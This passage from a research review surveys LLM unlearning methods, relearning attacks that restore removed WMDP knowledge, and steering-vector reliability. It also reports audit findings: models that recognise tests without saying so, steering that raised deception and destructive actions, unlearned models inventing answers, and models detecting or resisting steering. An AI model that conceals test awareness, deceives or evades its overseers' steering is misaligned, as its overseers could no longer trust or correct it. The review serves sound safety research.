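$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert h' - c\,u\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert h' - h\rVert^2,$$

where $u$ is a random direction and $c$ sets the length of the target. All text in the forget set has the same target, so if training succeeds, the later layers receive little information about what the question was.

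The random direction is unlikely to match a concept in the model. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with 4,096 dimensions, its cosine similarity to the direction for a given concept is at most 0.05 in size with a probability of at least 98.8%. But the direction has to stay the same throughout training. In a variant that adds the random vector to the original activation, a fixed vector cut Zephyr-7B's WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 26.5%. Drawing a new vector at every step left it at 53.1%, because the pulls in different directions cancelled out.

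None of these losses measures whether the knowledge is still in the weights. A small change that keeps the knowledge from reaching the output can satisfy NPO, and one that disrupts a single layer can satisfy RMU.

### Forgetting the topic or losing the ability to answer

The two kinds of method fail in different ways. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027; first released in October 2025) is a benchmark that compared twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. NPO and RMU seemed to remove knowledge about equally well when tested on multiple-choice questions, with accuracies of 28% and 27%. When the models had to write their own answers, 2% of the NPO model's responses implied the correct answer, compared with 16% for RMU, 18% for representation rerouting (the circuit-breaker method) and 70% for the original model.

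NPO's low score is partly a sign of damage. The NPO model wrote "@nate" repeatedly when asked about a risk in virus research. It also gave low scores to all four answer letters, while RMU mainly changed their ranking. The RMU version of Qwen2.5-14B still solved 90% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while the NPO version solved none. The NPO version still scored 72% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, close to the RMU version's 76%, so multiple-choice tests alone would not have revealed the damage.

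### What brings the knowledge back

Fan and colleagues then trained the edited models further, either for 100 steps on the forget set or for 250 steps on unrelated tasks. The table shows WMDP accuracy for Qwen2.5-14B.

| Further training | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 32% |
| Forget set | 69% | 79% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60% | 32% |
| Logical relations between sentences (MNLI) | 70% | 35% |
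| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 53% | 36% |

NPO resisted training on the forget set slightly better than RMU did. In the Llama model, output-level methods were also generally more resistant than RMU and representation rerouting. But the difference between the methods is small compared with how much knowledge came back in both.

Training on MNLI, an unrelated task, restored NPO's accuracy as fully as training on the forget set did. MNLI's sentence pairs can't have taught the model the answers to WMDP questions, so most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights. RMU's accuracy barely changed after training on unrelated tasks, which suggests that RMU blocks the topic more selectively. But training on the forget set raised its accuracy to 79%, so this resistance to unrelated training doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

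Even removing a second topic can partly restore knowledge of the first. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to lower Llama 2 7B's accuracy on biology questions from 64.0% to 36.3%. Biology accuracy rose to 41.1% after they also removed chemistry, and to 44.7% after they removed physics. The gradients for different topics pointed in partly opposite directions in most layers, so each new edit partly reversed the earlier ones. RMU and NPO also did much worse after four topics than after one.

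Their own method inserts projections after some MLP blocks to remove a few directions from the activations, and trains these projections with an output-level loss. Later projections can't restore a direction that an earlier one removed, so the edits interfere less. After relearning on related biology topics, accuracy on the removed topic was 38.3%, compared with 50.6% for the best alternative. But the original weights don't change, so the method blocks the knowledge at certain layers without erasing it.

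### A later study with the opposite ranking

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026), Xiao, Xu and colleagues reported results for Llama-3.1-8B that favour activation targets. They removed a set of facts, trained the model again on 80% of them, and tested it on the other 20%, so a rise in accuracy can't come simply from teaching the model the tested facts again. Each cell shows accuracy after unlearning and then after relearning. MLP Breaking is a representation-level method that pushes the outputs of MLP blocks towards a right angle with the original ones. The Years dataset contains the dates of twentieth-century events.

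| Method | WMDP, cybersecurity | WMDP, biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.1% → 57.0% | 29.0% → 69.0% | 46.1% → 64.0% |
| NPO | 23.9% → 57.1% | 25.9% → 66.7% | 27.9% → 63.4% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 33.0% → 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |

Models trained with the output-level methods recovered almost all the WMDP knowledge that the methods were meant to remove. RMU prevented recovery much better than those methods in biology, slightly better in cybersecurity and no better on Years.

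Test length may explain part of the disagreement with Fan and colleagues, who stopped relearning after 100 steps of four passages each. Xiao and colleagues went through the WMDP relearning data 100 times and reported the highest smoothed accuracy reached during that process. A method that only slows relearning could do well in the short test and fail the long one.

A second explanation is damage to the model. In the Llama experiments of Fan and colleagues, the model scored 46% on MMLU after NPO and 60% after RMU. In the experiments of Xiao and colleagues, RMU left the lower score, with 52.8% against 60.6% for NPO after the cybersecurity edit and 45.5% against 51.9% after the biology edit. In both studies, the method that resisted recovery better on WMDP had also done more harm to general knowledge. A badly damaged model may be slower to recover anything. If so, the rankings depend more on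 how strongly the researchers applied each method than on where they set the target.

Xiao and colleagues also trained the edited models further to push their MLP activations back towards the original ones. This raised the gradient-ascent model's accuracy on cybersecurity from 25.2% to 58.6%. Ordinary relearning had already raised it to 57.0%, so the new test adds little evidence that output-level edits leave the internal states intact. The test didn't include RMU, and the methods that withstood it combined an activation target with further protections.

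### Changing the minor components

Those protections rest on a finding about where unlearning changes the activations. Xiao and colleagues split the activations on the forget set into principal components, ordered by how much the activations vary along each. Gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking all made most of their changes along the first few components, which carry patterns common to many texts. Relearning reversed changes along these components far more than changes along the minor ones, often undoing over 90% of the change along the largest components.

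They derive an approximate rule for this. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$, then after $T$ steps of relearning the share of the change that relearning has undone is

$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

for some constant $c$. Suppose one component has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1. When relearning has undone 95% of the change along the first, it has undone only 3% along the second. By this rule alone, the minor component would also recover after 100 times as many steps. Xiao and colleagues argue that it wouldn't, because minor components mostly encode details of individual texts, and the relearning gradients for different texts cancel out. The derivation treats the network as linear for small changes in its weights, so it explains the pattern better than it predicts exact figures.

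Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the loss. For example, if the original activation is $(10, 1)$ and the first coordinate is dominant, MLP Breaking pushes against the whole vector, ten times as hard on the first coordinate as on the second. With MCU, the loss depends only on the second coordinate, so training moves the activation towards $(10, 0)$.

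This alone helped only a little. The table shows accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after relearning. CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations) is an earlier technique that removes common directions from the gradient before each weight update.

| Added to the loss | RMU | MLP Breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.6% | 55.8% |
| MCU | 53.9% | 52.0% |
| CIR | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| CIR and MCU | 43.3% | 31.6% |

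Most of the improvement for MLP Breaking comes from CIR. MCU's additional contribution seems to depend on removing the dominant directions, because removing 32 random ones gave 37.6%, no better than CIR alone. The combined method kept MMLU at 64.7%, against the original model's 65.1%, so damage to the model can't explain its resistance. In the test aimed at activations, its accuracy rose only from 25.8% to 28.7%. Another technique, which searches for weights that can change with little effect on the loss, worked better than MCU when combined with MLP Breaking and CIR on this dataset (28.5%), but worse on the other two.

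The results don't include CIR with gradient ascent or NPO. Both losses also concentrate their changes in the dominant components, so the filter might help them too. Until someone tests this, the strong results can only be attributed to the combination of an activation target and gradient filtering. The poor results for plain RMU and MLP Breaking suggest that the target alone contributes little. Fan and colleagues likewise found that additions designed for robustness usually improved resistance with either kind of loss.

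### The same outputs from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested how much a perfect output-level target could achieve. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English only to show what perfect unlearning of Korean would look like. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the KL divergence between the two models was close to zero.

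The two models now behaved almost identically, but when the researchers trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The two imitators produced nearly the same outputs, but only the formerly bilingual one had started from weights that encoded Korean.

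This suggests a way to make ordinary unlearning last. The editor applies an unlearning method, then trains a fresh model to imitate the edited one on general text. Lee and colleagues did this with gradient difference, RMU, and a method that makes predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. In every case the fresh model relearned more slowly than the edited model, and sometimes nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. The fresh model learns only from the edited model's outputs, even when RMU has scrambled the activations behind them, so the final training target is output-level whichever unlearning method came first.

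The benefit of training a fresh model to copy the unlearned one was smallest for RMU in an experiment that removed multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The fresh model can only be as good as the model it copies, and the RMU model had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, with 6.8% remaining on multiplication and division. The uncertainty method had left 80% and 1.3%, respectively.

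Training from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the edited model's weights $\theta$ and then repairing them by imitation:

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus 0.06 times a random number. A larger $\alpha$ made relearning slower but the repair longer. At the strongest settings, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation.

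On WMDP, a milder version made both the uncertainty method and RMU more resistant in Gemma-2-2B, but it lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88% on average. Other methods had similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the short repair, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data.

### Side effects of the target vector

Dang and colleagues replaced RMU's random vector with vectors for particular concepts, taken from the weights of linear probes. Unlearning worked about as well, but the models also changed in ways that matched the concept. A truthfulness vector raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA from 28.2% to 34.1%, while accuracy with a random vector was 28.6%. Adding the same kind of vector at run time also changed truthfulness but didn't selectively reduce WMDP accuracy, so the unlearning comes from training on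 the forget set.

The side effects extended well beyond the forgotten topic. With a vector computed from harmful and harmless instructions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 100% of harmless instructions, up from 3.8%. Its MMLU score was still 62.5%, so the usual check on retained knowledge would not have revealed the problem. The retain loss may have failed to prevent these refusals because the retain set was Wikipedia text, which contains few instructions.

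Random vectors can have side effects too. After an edit that used one, Mistral-7B classified 93.2% of positive film reviews as neither positive nor negative, which the original model never did. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may only mask the knowledge they were meant to remove.

A refusal vector could be useful if it made the model admit that it no longer knows something. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, found that RMU models often make things up instead. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn over heart risks, one model invented a description. Their method, ReVa, takes an RMU model and trains its activations on forgotten topics towards a refusal vector. Its rate of refusals that persisted when the user asked again was nearly double that of the second-best method. A method that only trained the model to say "I don't know" produced many refusals,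 but the model could still use much of the knowledge to answer multiple-choice questions.

### Making toxic text look harmless inside the model

A random target moves activations away from the unwanted content without specifying what should replace it. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) uses a more specific target. Its method, REPO, is designed to make the activations for paired toxic and harmless continuations of the same prompt indistinguishable.

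A small network, the discriminator, reads the activation at each token and estimates the probability that it came from a toxic continuation. The discriminator learns to lower its cross-entropy loss $L_{\text{disc}}$, while the language model learns to raise it by minimising

$$\alpha L_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha)L_{\text{disc}}.$$

If the discriminator can do no better than 50% on any token, its loss is 0.69. The retain term is the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on harmless text.

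The table shows average toxicity on prompts from a separate dataset, before and after relearning on ten toxic examples. The unedited models scored 0.513 (GPT-2 Medium) and 0.486 (Gemma 2B). DPO trains on the same kind of pairs as REPO, but its loss is computed from the probabilities of the two continuations in each pair.

| Method | Unwanted text: loss on | GPT-2 Medium | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
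| REPO | Activations | 0.206 → 0.294 | 0.215 → 0.257 |
| DPO | Output probabilities | 0.224 → 0.357 | 0.244 → 0.304 |
| NPO | Output probabilities | 0.230 → 0.377 | 0.439 → 0.461 |
| RMU | Activations | 0.363 → 0.463 | 0.356 → 0.579 |
| Circuit breakers | Activations | 0.332 → 0.678 | 0.412 → 0.402 |

In both models, REPO did best, but RMU ended up more toxic than DPO and NPO. An activation target is therefore not enough to make detoxification last. Some final scores are higher than those of the unedited models, so the ten examples must have taught new toxicity as well as restoring the old.

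REPO's advantage over RMU and circuit breakers probably comes largely from its paired data, in which each toxic continuation has a harmless counterpart. It also depends on REPO working token by token. When Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues averaged activations over segments before passing them to the discriminator, the changes spread to harmless tokens, and the balance between detoxification and language ability got worse. The discriminator takes the last block's activations as input, so REPO's target is closer to an output-level one than RMU's is.

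## When do steering vectors fail?

A steering vector can work well on average and still shift the model's behaviour the wrong way on many inputs. This happens most often when the examples used to compute the vector give different directions for the behaviour. Steering can also change related behaviour that the usual tests don't cover. Until recently, a plain instruction in the prompt usually worked better than steering.

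### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early evaluations mostly reported average effects, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each input in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They made CAA vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly about personality and attitudes, and added them to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. For each input, they subtracted the model's score for the other answer from its score for the answer that shows the behaviour. An input's steerability is the slope of this difference as steering strength increases. A negative slope means the vector moves the model away from the behaviour it was meant to promote.

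Every behaviour had some inputs with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half the inputs had them. An average can hide this. If 60 inputs have a slope of 2 and 40 have a slope of −1, the average is 0.8, which looks like a success.

Some of the variation came from the answer letters. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters so that they cancelled out of the vector, but the model still responded more strongly to the vector when a particular letter labelled the answer showing the behaviour. That letter was "B" for one corrigibility dataset and "A" for one about self-awareness. Balancing the examples can't fix this, because the bias is in how the model responds to the vector. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

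They also tested the vectors on prompts with added instructions to encourage or discourage the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts mostly kept working, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. The vectors transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback, because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

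### Two warning signs in the activations

The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025; released publicly in 2026) found two measurements that help predict, before steering, whether a vector is likely to fail. Braun computed vectors for 36 similar datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 pairs of examples for each, and tested them on 500 other prompts.

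The first measurement is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. Here are two sets of four differences with the same average.

| Set | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Average | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.89 |
| Inconsistent | (4, 3) | (4, −3) | (−2, 3) | (−2, −3) | (1, 0) | 0.12 |

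Both sets give the steering vector $(1, 0)$. In the consistent set, the behaviour always goes with a higher first number, so adding the vector should help. In the inconsistent set, the behaviour goes with a lower first number in half the pairs, and adding the vector moves inputs like those in the wrong direction. Adding more pairs of the same kinds would not change the average, so a vector can be very stable and still steer unreliably.

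The second measurement is how well the two groups of activations separate along the vector. If $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the groups' average positions along it, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ their standard deviations, the discriminability index is

$$d' = \frac{|\mu^+ - \mu^-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}.$$

Suppose the average position is 2 for examples with the behaviour and 0 for examples without it. If both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and they hardly overlap. If both have a standard deviation of 4, $d'$ is 0.5 and, assuming the positions are normally distributed, a random example with the behaviour lies below a random example without it about 36% of the time. Adding the vector moves every activation up by 2, which makes little difference to an input that starts at −4.

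Higher values of both measurements predicted larger steering effects and fewer inputs steered in the wrong direction. The two measurements correlate with each other, so they partly measure the same thing. Braun compared seven ways of writing the prompts, with and without instructions, worked examples and a supplied answer. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and mostly on the same datasets.

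Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The evidence is correlational and comes from one older model answering multiple-choice questions. Still, both measurements use only activations that one has to compute anyway, so checking them takes little extra compute.

### The setting matters more than the vector

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox et al., 2026) tests transfer on a task that involves written reasoning. The researchers added a misleading cue to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain wrong answer. Models often choose that answer without mentioning the cue in their chain of thought, so the reasoning is a poor guide to what influenced them. The researchers computed vectors from the difference between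 reasoning that mentions the cue and reasoning that doesn't, and used them to steer three models towards mentioning it.

Steering worked reliably only in the largest model, Gemma-3 12B. With the Stanford cue, steering raised the share of reasoning traces that mentioned the cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) and 6 on GPQA (difficult science questions). In Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3.5 9B, the changes were mostly close to zero.

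The net effects are small because larger changes in opposite directions partly cancel. On GPQA, steering made Gemma-3 12B mention the Stanford cue in 22% of traces where it previously hadn't, but stop mentioning it in another 16%. Counting only the first group would make the vector look far better than it was.

Where steering worked, the choice of vector hardly mattered. Vectors made from other cues or datasets, or by quite different methods, worked about as well as vectors made for the setting. Across the three models, a transferred vector's effect correlated strongly with the effect of the new setting's own vector (0.87 across cues and 0.97 across datasets), but barely with the transferred vector's effect in its original setting (0.11 and 0.22). The high correlations are somewhat inflated because both effects were measured on the same questions, but a check with separate questions supported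 the same conclusion. The result also fits Tan and colleagues' finding that steerability depends mostly on the dataset.

On MMLU, steering made Gemma-3 12B choose the suggested answer slightly more often (35% of the time instead of 32%), but the share of those cases in which it didn't mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%. Steering therefore didn't seem to simply draw the model's attention to the cue, since the model followed the cue only slightly more. Steering lowered accuracy by at most 7 percentage points and made incoherent reasoning slightly more common.

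The researchers chose the layer separately for each combination of model, dataset and cue, so some of the differences between datasets may be due to the choice of layer. They based this choice on how well a probe could predict whether the model would mention the cue. Across the four GPQA cues, the probe's accuracy was unrelated to the effect of steering. Separation by a trained probe may therefore be less reliable for predicting when steering will fail than separation along the steering vector itself, although four cues are too few to be sure.

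### Steering compared with prompting

If a short instruction works, there is little reason to change activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark behind the RePS scores given earlier, compares prompting with steering on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating pulls it down. The scores here are averages over both models and two layers in each.

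| Method | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Probe weights | 0.098 |

Difference in means had the highest average score of any method at detecting whether a text contained a concept, so its poor steering scores don't mean that it found the wrong concept. With every method, stronger steering made the model follow the instruction less well, and at the earlier layers it eventually reduced the concept score too.

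Some of these low scores probably reflect the implementation more than the method. A simple vector trained with cross-entropy averaged only 0.026 in the original study, but a similar vector did far better in the later RePS experiments. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, likewise argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders. Using a supervised method to choose and label features, they got scores close to LoRA's.

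Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found a way to close the remaining gap by copying what a prompt does to the activations. They took replies that a model had written under an instruction such as "be sycophantic", ran the same text through the model with and without the instruction, and subtracted the activations. The difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method therefore computes a separate strength for each token:

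$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\,z,$$

where $z$ is the steering vector, and $w$ and $b$ determine how strongly to steer at an activation $h$. If $w \cdot h + b$ is −1 at one token and 3 at another, the method leaves the first alone and adds $3\alpha z$ at the second.

Heyman and Vandeputte trained these parameters in two ways. The first used a representation-level objective, matching the model's activations to those produced by the prompt. The second used a token-level target, making the words of the prompted reply more likely. They also tried both with a constant strength, so the experiment compares the two kinds of target fairly directly. The table gives AxBench scores at layer 20 of each model for the versions that steer at every layer.

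| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Constant strength, trained on words | 0.792 | 0.757 |
| Constant strength, trained on activations | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Strength varies by token, trained on words | 0.690 | 0.827 |
| Strength varies by token, trained on activations | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The activation target did much better in three of the four comparisons and about equally well in the other. With varying strengths, it also beat prompting in both models, though the smaller model's replies became noticeably less relevant to the question. On tests of personality traits, this version beat prompting in all three models tested.

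The ranking reversed for instructions about format, such as including a certain number of sections. The word target usually worked better for these, though neither target consistently beat prompting. For some of them, training barely brought the activations closer to those produced by the prompt, presumably because a single direction couldn't reproduce the prompt's effect. The word target requires only the right output, so training can find another way to produce it. An activation target is therefore a good choice only when training can bring the model's activations close to it.

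### Helpful and harmful features in one vector

Steering usually changes every dimension of an activation, including those that have little to do with the target behaviour. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by steering one dimension at a time in LLaMA2-7B-Chat while it answered yes/no questions. They tried every fourth of the 128 dimensions in one attention head. Steering some dimensions raised accuracy, steering others lowered it, and steering the rest had no effect.

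The unsteered model got 70.52% of the questions right. Steering the whole head raised this to 71.56% with ITI and 73.70% with a newer method, while steering only the 84th dimension raised it to 74.53%. The explanation is that each number in an activation multiplies one column of the next weight matrix:

$$Wx = \sum_i x_i\, W_{:,i}.$$

Different columns make different output words more likely, so changing the whole vector mixes useful and harmful changes.

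The best of 32 dimensions will look good partly by chance, and the lead over the newer method is less than one percentage point. In the researchers' example, the 84th dimension makes "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. If most correct answers are "yes", this shift alone would raise accuracy, even if the model understood the questions no better.

The full method chooses dimensions by how consistently they differ between good and bad examples. The first number in the inconsistent set of differences above is positive in two pairs and negative in two, so it would get the lowest possible score. Feng and colleagues report that steering at most 100 dimensions chosen this way worked better than existing methods on several tasks.

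### Three kinds of specificity

Even a vector with the intended effect can do damage that common tests miss. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that unrelated abilities, such as fluency and mathematics, stay the same.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same.
- Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also stays the same under changed conditions, such as an attack.

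Their test case was steering models to refuse fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, while still refusing harmful ones. They compared five steering methods in four models. All five methods took refusal of harmful requests into account when computing the vector. The table shows the results for difference in means, before and after steering. The safety score runs from 0 to 1.

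| Model | Share of harmless requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety on harmful requests with attack text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Steering seemed to make Gemma both more helpful and slightly safer until the researchers added attack text. Under attack, every method made every model less safe, including a method designed to keep the direction for over-refusal separate from the one for refusing harmful requests. In three of the four models, that method slightly improved safety on harmful requests without attack text. Steering mostly preserved general abilities, with a few exceptions such as one trained vector that badly damaged Qwen.

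This pattern may occur because steering uses up a safety margin that ordinary tests don't measure. Suppose a model refuses when some number in its activation is above 2. A harmful request sets that number to 5, an attack lowers it by 2, and steering lowers it by 1.5. The model still refuses after the attack alone (3) or steering alone (3.5), but complies after both (1.5). Testing the steered model without attack text would cover only the 3.5 case, in which it still refuses.

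### Steering in safety audits

AI developers also use steering to study models before release, especially models that can tell when someone is testing them. Such a model might behave well only because it recognises the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the safety report published with the models) says that Mythos 5 often showed this awareness and did not always say so. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one way to detect unspoken awareness, using a model they trained to translate activations into text. They used it in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

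Detecting that a model is aware of being tested doesn't show whether the awareness affects its behaviour. Steering can test this by suppressing the representation of that awareness and checking whether the model behaves worse. When Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, the model's behaviour got slightly worse. In Claude Opus 4.7, the same kind of steering increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

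Anthropic reported internal signs that test awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A steering experiment could help provide one, but the vector might not work on every transcript, and a strong one could make the model behave worse simply by disrupting it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that steering towards test awareness made open models say more often that they were being tested, but the size of the effect varied greatly between models, and strong steering damaged performance in general.

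Other audit results show that a vector's effect can be hard to predict from its name. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods used for Claude Mythos Preview, steering with vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions, while vectors for negative emotions reduced them. Failure First's *350 mythos system card analysis* describes features that promoted forbidden actions at low activation and suppressed them at high activation, so a test at one strength could be wrong about the direction of the effect at another.

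Anthropic also planned to use steering in a released product. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's plan to limit Fable 5's help with developing frontier models without telling users, through methods such as steering vectors and prompt changes. After strong criticism, Anthropic dropped the hidden version within 48 hours.

### Can a model notice or resist steering?

Audits of this kind assume that the model can't tell that someone is changing its activations. Without special training, models rarely notice. In an experiment covered by Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026), Claude Opus noticed an added concept about one time in five and reported none in 100 trials where no concept was added. In *LLM Introspection* (2026), Shiller repeated such experiments on many models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller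 argues that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, though the strongest models are hard for outsiders to test.

Training makes models much better at detecting steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a concept vector and to name the concept. On new concepts, Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, again with no false alarms on unsteered inputs. The models had learned to recognise particular directions rather than disturbances in general. Gemma 2 9B detected vectors made by other methods if their cosine similarity to vectors made by the training method was above about 0.6, but almost never below that.

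Noticing the vector didn't help the models resist it. In a test where steering pushed models towards wrong answers to factual questions, it succeeded more often in all five fine-tuned models than in the original versions. In Gemma 2 9B, the success rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% after fine-tuning. Part of the reason is that strong steering made the original models incoherent, and incoherent answers counted as failures, while the fine-tuned models stayed fluent.

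Models occasionally recover from steering without any training to detect it. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models towards irrelevant topics while the models answered questions. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer, even though the steering continued. It did this in 3.8% of its replies, compared with less than 1% for the four smaller models. Telling it to stop if it noticed itself going off-topic raised its rate to 14.8%.

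Much of this self-correction seems to be a reaction to the off-topic text itself. When the researchers gave an unsteered model the off-topic beginning of a reply, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did. But after a correction, the steered model stayed on topic better than the on-topic text alone could explain. McKenzie and colleagues note that this resistance could protect a model from malicious steering, but could also weaken steering that developers use for safety.

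### What a training target inherits

These studies of failure didn't train any model's weights towards a steering vector, so we can only infer which problems would also affect that kind of training. Any flaw in the direction itself should affect the trained model too. If the pairs disagree, as in the inconsistent set above, training towards their average would build the same error into the weights. Training would also build in unrelated features of the vector, as the over-refusal in Dang and colleagues' unlearning experiments showed.

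Damage to related behaviour could also carry over, but trained weights, unlike a constant vector, can learn to treat different kinds of request differently. The loss can include harmless requests, harmful requests and harmful requests with attack text, each with its own target. Variation between inputs would remain a problem if the loss used the same shift everywhere, but a separate target for each input could reduce it.

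Some failures mostly concern run-time use. A weight edit doesn't require choosing a strength for each new prompt or adding the same vector at every token. The detection and recovery experiments also added the vector while the model was running, and none tested whether a model can detect a change to its own weights. For a weight edit, the closest equivalent of resistance is further fine-tuning, which can restore the old behaviour while barely changing the edited direction.
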